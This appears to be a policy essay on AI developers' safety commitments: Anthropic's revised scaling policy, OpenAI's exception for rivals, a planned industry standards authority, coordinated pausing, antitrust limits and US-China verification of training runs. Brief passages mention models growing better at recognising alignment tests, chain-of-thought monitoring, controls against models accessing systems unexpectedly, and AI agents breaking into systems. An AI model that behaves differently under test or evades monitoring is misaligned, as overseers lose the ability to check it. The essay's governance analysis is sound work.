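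The first of these promises closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team gives up its lead to improve safety but has no lead to give up when the race is close. The second resembles the assurance game, in which a firm complies if its rivals do. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, and the company admits that it will often have too little information to know which situation it is in.

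Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had broken its word. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge changes on their merits, and that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. One reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, meant to hold even if the company was later tempted to abandon it. If staff described the policy that way, a footnote allowing an exception is a poor defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word.

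thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund share the worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They disliked the new version at first but became more positive about it, especially because its published safety goals and regular risk reports, which cover some internal models, make Anthropic more transparent. They worried less than other critics about losing the pause, partly because they already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause and partly because the commitment had always had an exception. On balance, they think it better to be honest about real constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour, and they point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

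The argument for honesty is good, but the old promise could have been useful even if Anthropic had eventually broken it, because breaking it in public would have embarrassed the company and warned everyone else. Under the new policy, Anthropic can publish a finding that the risk is unacceptably high and carry on without breaking any rule. It still does the analysis, but no result requires it to stop a run.

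Williams and Freund also thought that a company so worried about collective action should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done so, with its proposals of June and November. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require it. Its summer pauses and November delay suggest that it meant this, at least for pauses of a few weeks. The original commitment covered the harder case, in which the safeguards might take a year and a rival might not wait.

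### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

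These conditions make the exception narrower than it sounds. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should at least find out if it lowers its standards. If every developer had the same clause and obeyed it, none would lower its standards, because none would be the first to release a dangerous system without safeguards. But if one developer had no such policy or ignored its own, OpenAI could lower its standards to just above that developer's, and OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met the conditions.

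The exception refers to a rival's release, which everyone can see. A developer deciding whether to start a training run usually can't see whether its rivals have done a safety analysis for theirs. It has to guess, and people under pressure may find it convenient to assume that rivals skipped the analysis.

### Competing to look responsible

Competition can also strengthen the incentive to comply. If skipping the analysis would cost Larkspur 5 in lost staff and customers, that loss deters it as much as a penalty of 5 would, and no regulator has to collect it. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on this mechanism, which he says works through recruits and sometimes through customers and the media.

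Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best evidence that one company's safety policy can lead competitors to adopt similar ones. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version, and that some companies also copied its filters for blocking help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and say that the frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Governments also helped, since sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety policies, but OpenAI had published its first framework five months earlier.

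The measures that spread were mostly documents and filters, which a company can adopt without giving up a launch. When Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025, it found that it could do so alone at a reasonable cost, but it dropped the pause because it expected later safeguards to be much more expensive. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if this costs no more than it cost the rival, but it won't necessarily delay anything for it.

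thezvi likes the recruitment effect but suspects that it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice for that reason, and the company that lost her may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. He also notes that Anthropic has to build frontier models in order to set an example, which encourages others to build them faster. Amodei concedes that a company could set the example from second place, so the argument doesn't require Anthropic to lead.

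For a pre-run requirement, the main weakness is that recruits and customers can't see whether a developer did the analysis. Larkspur gets no credit for stopping a bad run unless it tells people, and Marlow loses nothing by skipping an analysis if nobody finds out. Publishing the date on which a reviewer accepted each safety case would take a developer very little effort and give recruits something to compare. If other companies followed Anthropic when it promised to pause, some may also follow it in dropping the promise.

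### Does a delay hand the lead to someone less careful?

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause is a version of the most common argument against delay. The argument holds only if the delay is longer than the developer's lead, the rival that overtakes the developer is less careful, and that rival doesn't slow down too.

Amodei estimates that a leading American developer is, in most cases, no more than a few months ahead of its American competitors, so a long pause would probably make it lose its lead. But not every rich company is close behind. On the only comparable perplexity scores, Microsoft's model had covered about 60% of the distance between GPT-4 and the OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. These scores leave out gains from RL and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of which finished product is better.

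Chinese developers are further behind, by six to twelve months in Amodei's estimate. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier forward after catching up. A company can often catch up by copying methods that others have shown to work, but it has nobody to copy once it is in front. If followers depend on the leader in this way, a delay by the leader slows them down too.

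Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, may be closer. Epoch put their average lag at about three months in October 2025. That is hard to reconcile with its figure for China, since Chinese developers had by then released many of the best open models. Both estimates also predate the models of 2026. Even a three-month gap matters for safety, because a developer can't recall open weights or force users to keep the safeguards. If such a model will match Larkspur's in the summer, a delay in the spring adds only a few months to prepare for it.

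A routine pre-run analysis is much shorter than any of these gaps, but the delays add up. Suppose Larkspur does four large runs a year, one after another, and each analysis delays the work by two weeks. It loses eight weeks a year to a rival that skips the analysis. At that rate, a three-month lead would last about 20 months and a seven-month lead nearly four years. Larkspur could make its lead last longer by doing much of the analysis during the previous run.

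The pauses of 2026 were a small test of how pausing affects a developer's competitive position. OpenAI held back its largest run for about six weeks and still launched Astra days after restarting it. If OpenAI lost customers that summer and autumn, Anthropic most likely gained them, since its revenue was growing very fast. But Anthropic had also paused some of its training, so the lead would have passed to another developer that had paused. A few weeks' delay is too short to show what would happen in a longer one, and both companies kept selling their existing models throughout.

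It is harder to judge whether the rival is less careful, because every developer can say that about the others. Anthropic has a better case than most because it publishes so much, but its RL environments had serious flaws too. A developer that uses this argument should be able to name the rival it fears and show which safeguards that rival lacks.

The effect of a delay also depends on how the developer uses it. Anthropic postponed pretraining partly to protect its model weights. If a competitor steals the weights, the developer loses its lead however quickly it trained the model, so time spent on security can preserve a lead as well as use it up. The argument against delay is strongest when one company halts alone for a year or more, which is longer than nearly all of these estimates.

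## Agreements between companies and between states

If a halt hurts a company most when it halts alone, the obvious remedy is for its rivals to halt on the same terms. Suppose Larkspur and Marlow each spend two weeks on a safety analysis before every large run. Both still pay for idle processors and make sales later, but neither falls behind the other.

For the agreement to work, both companies need the same trigger for safety analysis, or Marlow can call its run small. The agreement has to include every developer close enough to the frontier to profit from the others' caution. Someone has to inspect members' clusters, because Larkspur can't see Marlow's. A member that breaks the rule has to lose more than it gained by breaking it. The penalty in the two-firm example would work equally well whether a regulator or the other members imposed it.

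### The planned standards authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

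The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported later that month that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but it was still a plan in early December.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

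According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. The founders haven't decided whether it should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

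None of these functions is to approve a safety analysis before a training run. The third comes closest, since a company that had promised such an analysis might have to show the authority that it had done one. Companies that had made no promises would not have to show anything.

The authority's independence is also unsettled. The working group has discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject very well, but the authority would accredit auditors such as METR and set standards for OpenAI, so both would have conflicts of interest. Some of the people on the group's lists had not been formally approached, so these conflicts may never arise. The authority's dependence on its members' money is harder to avoid, though a fixed levy that members can't withhold after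 an unfavourable decision would help.

Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports describe no enforcement powers. Under the published plan, therefore, the authority couldn't make a member stop a training run.

### Where FINRA gets its force

FINRA is a private organisation, but Congress gave it most of its power. A 1938 law let brokers form associations to regulate themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). With narrow exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must now belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

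Until 1983, a broker could stay out of the association and be regulated directly by the SEC instead. A developer that stayed out of the new authority would have no substitute regulator and would be subject only to whatever laws already applied to it.

Exclusion would also do little harm to an AI developer, which could still rent processors, train models and sell them. The authority would have more influence if large customers, insurers or government buyers required membership. Such a requirement would take years to establish and would work better for a product on sale than for a training run.

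Nuclear power offers some hope for an industry body that cannot shut down its members' operations. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes what happened after operators at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant were found asleep on duty. The institute's criticism of the company's management helped force out its top executives. Utilities believed that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, so they had a reason to put pressure on careless operators. AI companies may come to feel the same way. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut down Peach Bottom, and the institute's warnings carried more weight because a regulator could close plants.

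### Shared limits without numbers

While the authority was being planned, OpenAI published two proposals for what a common rule might contain. The first is the plan for perplexity limits in Jakub Pachocki's essay of 22 November. According to the Free Press Journal, his example of a milestone that developers might have to reach before crossing a limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model through its written chain of thought. He also wants shared norms under which developers would, in effect, attack each other's safety cases before a model is first used.

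Pachocki is in a hurry because he thinks AI could help produce major advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He expects today's alignment checks to work less well as models become better at recognising tests. AI will help with safety research too, but he doubts it will help enough to keep up.

OpenAI followed on 30 November with two principles. One is that there should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards will take "some degree of judgment", but does not say who would make those judgments.

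Neither proposal gives a value for the first limit, names a reviewer or sets a penalty. Without these, each company would decide for itself whether it had reached the milestone. PYMNTS also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to agree, object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

Companies will find it hard to agree on a limit because it affects them differently. OpenAI has had a model at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, against 0.819 for Microsoft's. A limit of 0.75 would restrict OpenAI almost at once and give Microsoft time to catch up. A limit of 0.65 would restrict neither for a while, and models would reach it only after passing through the range in which Pachocki expects surprising new abilities. Followers therefore have a commercial reason to want a limit that the leader will soon reach, while the leader has a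 reason to want one further off. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it proposed limits, but the value it accepts will matter more.

Requiring an analysis before each run spreads the burden more evenly, since everyone waits about the same time. But it does not cap capability, so it would not satisfy OpenAI's first principle. The two rules could be combined, with an analysis before every run and a stricter one at each limit.

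### Pausing together

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives more detail on what should happen when a model fails a test. It has five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. The developers then study the capability and add safeguards. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

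Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what holds the members to the pause:

| Version | What the developers accept | Who could make one stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing binding; the public may press them to pause | Nobody |
| Pausing agreement | A joint promise to pause under set conditions | The other members, if the promise is an enforceable contract |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and a failure by any of them triggers a pause | The members again, but on the auditor's finding |
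| Legal requirement | A duty to test, and to pause after a failure | A regulator or court |

The shared auditor clearly improves on the simple agreement because developers don't have to report their own failures. Under the simple agreement, a company that finds a dangerous capability has to report it, which halts its own work along with its rivals', so it will be tempted to score the test generously. But the auditor can only announce that a pause is due. If a member ignores the announcement, the others still have to sue, and a lawsuit is too slow to stop a six-week training run.

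Pausing for each other's failures can take a lot of time. Suppose five developers each fail two tests a year and each failure triggers a two-week pause. A developer that pauses only for its own failures loses four weeks a year. If all five pause every time and the pauses never overlap, each loses twenty weeks. They keep their relative positions, but they would probably argue hard about which work counts as "related".

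Coordinated pausing would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach. Other developers would have stopped the same kind of evaluation as soon as OpenAI reported the breach, and checked their sandboxes before resuming. Instead, each company decided for itself what to stop and when.

### Antitrust law

American competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

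A pact to slow AI development could fall into the first group. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it could look like an agreement to restrict output, and that a safety motive would probably not protect a pact whose only purpose was to restrict output. The law firm contrasts a collective promise to slow down with a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own schedule. The joint investment carries much less legal risk.

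Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes much the same distinction. Companies can probably share technical information about vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents, much as they share information about cyber threats under a 2014 policy from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Discussions of release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation are riskier.

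By that standard, the planned authority's work on incident reports and auditors looks fairly safe. A shared limit on perplexity is riskier, because the members would be agreeing not to improve their products beyond a certain level. A rule that no member starts a run until an outside reviewer accepts its safety case falls in between. It doesn't fix dates or capabilities, but it lets a reviewer chosen by the members delay a competitor.

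Courts have considered safety arguments for limiting competition before. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court said Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A decade later the court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped to pack a standards meeting with new members, who defeated by four votes a proposal to allow plastic conduit in a national safety code.

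Punishing a member also carries legal risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by telling its members to cut their private telephone and teletype links with a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. If Google and other cloud companies agreed to stop renting processors to a developer that skipped its safety analysis, that developer could make a similar complaint. FINRA can expel a firm with less legal risk because it acts under a federal statute and the SEC's supervision. Legal backing would give an AI authority its strongest sanction and some protection against antitrust claims when it used that sanction.

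Amodei acknowledged the problem in a footnote to his September essay and suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as narrow. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that some senators had meanwhile sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

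Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

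Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. One of them asked for prompt answers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days.

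A letter would help the planned authority get started, but it binds only the agency that writes it. A state attorney general or a competitor could still sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can usually collect three times its losses. Holland & Knight notes that existing laws for joint research and standard-setting give only partial protection. A law that required every developer to do the analysis would avoid most of this legal risk, since a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to prefer legislation, but it is a weak excuse for a company not to act on its own.

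### Firms that stay out

Meta is the most important company to have declined. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta thinks that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and that no single public or private body should govern AI. This view has some merit, because an error in a common standard would affect every company that follows it, and a body run by three competitors could easily write rules that suit their own methods.

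But Meta's position works for harms to a company's own customers, and less well for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer. It also gives the other companies no assurance that Meta is as careful as they are.

李 reports that the planned authority's first assessments probably won't cover Meta or many developers of open models, though its standards might apply to them later if their models pass a capability threshold. A private body can't impose its standards on a company that never joined. Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, but his company is not one of the authority's three founding companies.

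Newcomers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The conduit case shows that this fear is reasonable. The authority could reduce the danger by giving smaller developers and outside experts a majority of the votes on standards, publishing the reasons for each standard, and basing fees on revenue. Cohere would then have a say in the rules without paying for tests that only a frontier model needs.

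Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had earlier founded a safety group called the Frontier Model Forum. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation, and that this may not solve anything.

### Promises to governments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has the membership that the planned authority lacks. Its members include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. Meta could sign without changing its position because the accord calls for each company to supervise itself.

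The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce its controls. The controls should include monitoring to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

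That last deadline falls 124 days after the signing, almost enough time for three of Larkspur's runs. Still, the dates are an improvement on the original promise, and outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor. The published milestones don't require anyone to accept a safety analysis before training. A company's board committee might be able to stop a run if the board gives it that power, but the voluntary accord gives no such power to the auditor or the White House.

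Governments outside the United States have also obtained promises from AI companies. On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text at a remote meeting called by French President Emmanuel Macron. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement includes no timetable or sanctions. The text leaves each company to decide when to interrupt its models.

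Britain wants to raise the subject at the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. If countries also set different triggers for requiring safety analysis, a developer could train its models wherever the rule is loosest.

### The United States and China

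A rule that covered every American and European developer would still leave out Chinese developers. The last step in Amodei's September plan was an agreement that included undemocratic governments, and Holland & Knight calls that step the plan's most distant and speculative. Common Dreams quotes him calling a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

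American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the American side had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The channel could be valuable if AI agents from one country broke into systems in the other and the victims mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack. But it gives neither government a way to make the other stop a training run.

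A binding agreement would need inspection. The two countries would first have to agree on how to count the compute in a run, then declare their large data centres and account for their chips. The hardware records described earlier could help show what the chips had been used for. To enforce a pre-run requirement, inspectors would also have to match each large run to an accepted safety case. Each country could use its own reviewer, as long as the other could check that the reviewer had actually approved the safety case, perhaps without reading the technical details.

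Finding undeclared sites would be harder. About 8,000 chips of Larkspur's type, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw about 11 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts and be much easier to spot. A treaty could therefore catch fast secret runs more reliably than slow ones. That is a useful start, because a developer that takes a year to train a model gives up most of the advantage of cheating.

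Inspectors would also have to come often. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its timetable on how quickly a country could turn nuclear material into a weapon, and aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. If inspectors visit a data centre every 90 days, on dates its owner can't predict, they have only a 47% chance of arriving during a six-week run. Monthly visits would always catch the run with at least twelve days left to act.

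Even after a breach came to light, no court could force either country to obey. Each could threaten to resume its own runs or to restrict the other's supply of chips. But if the United States adopts the export controls Amodei wants, which according to InfoCom would also cover chipmaking equipment, it can't use those controls as a threat because they will already be in force. It could offer to relax some of them in return for inspections, and restore them if China broke the deal. China would then have something to lose by starting a forbidden run, but it would want an equally credible way to stop an American one.
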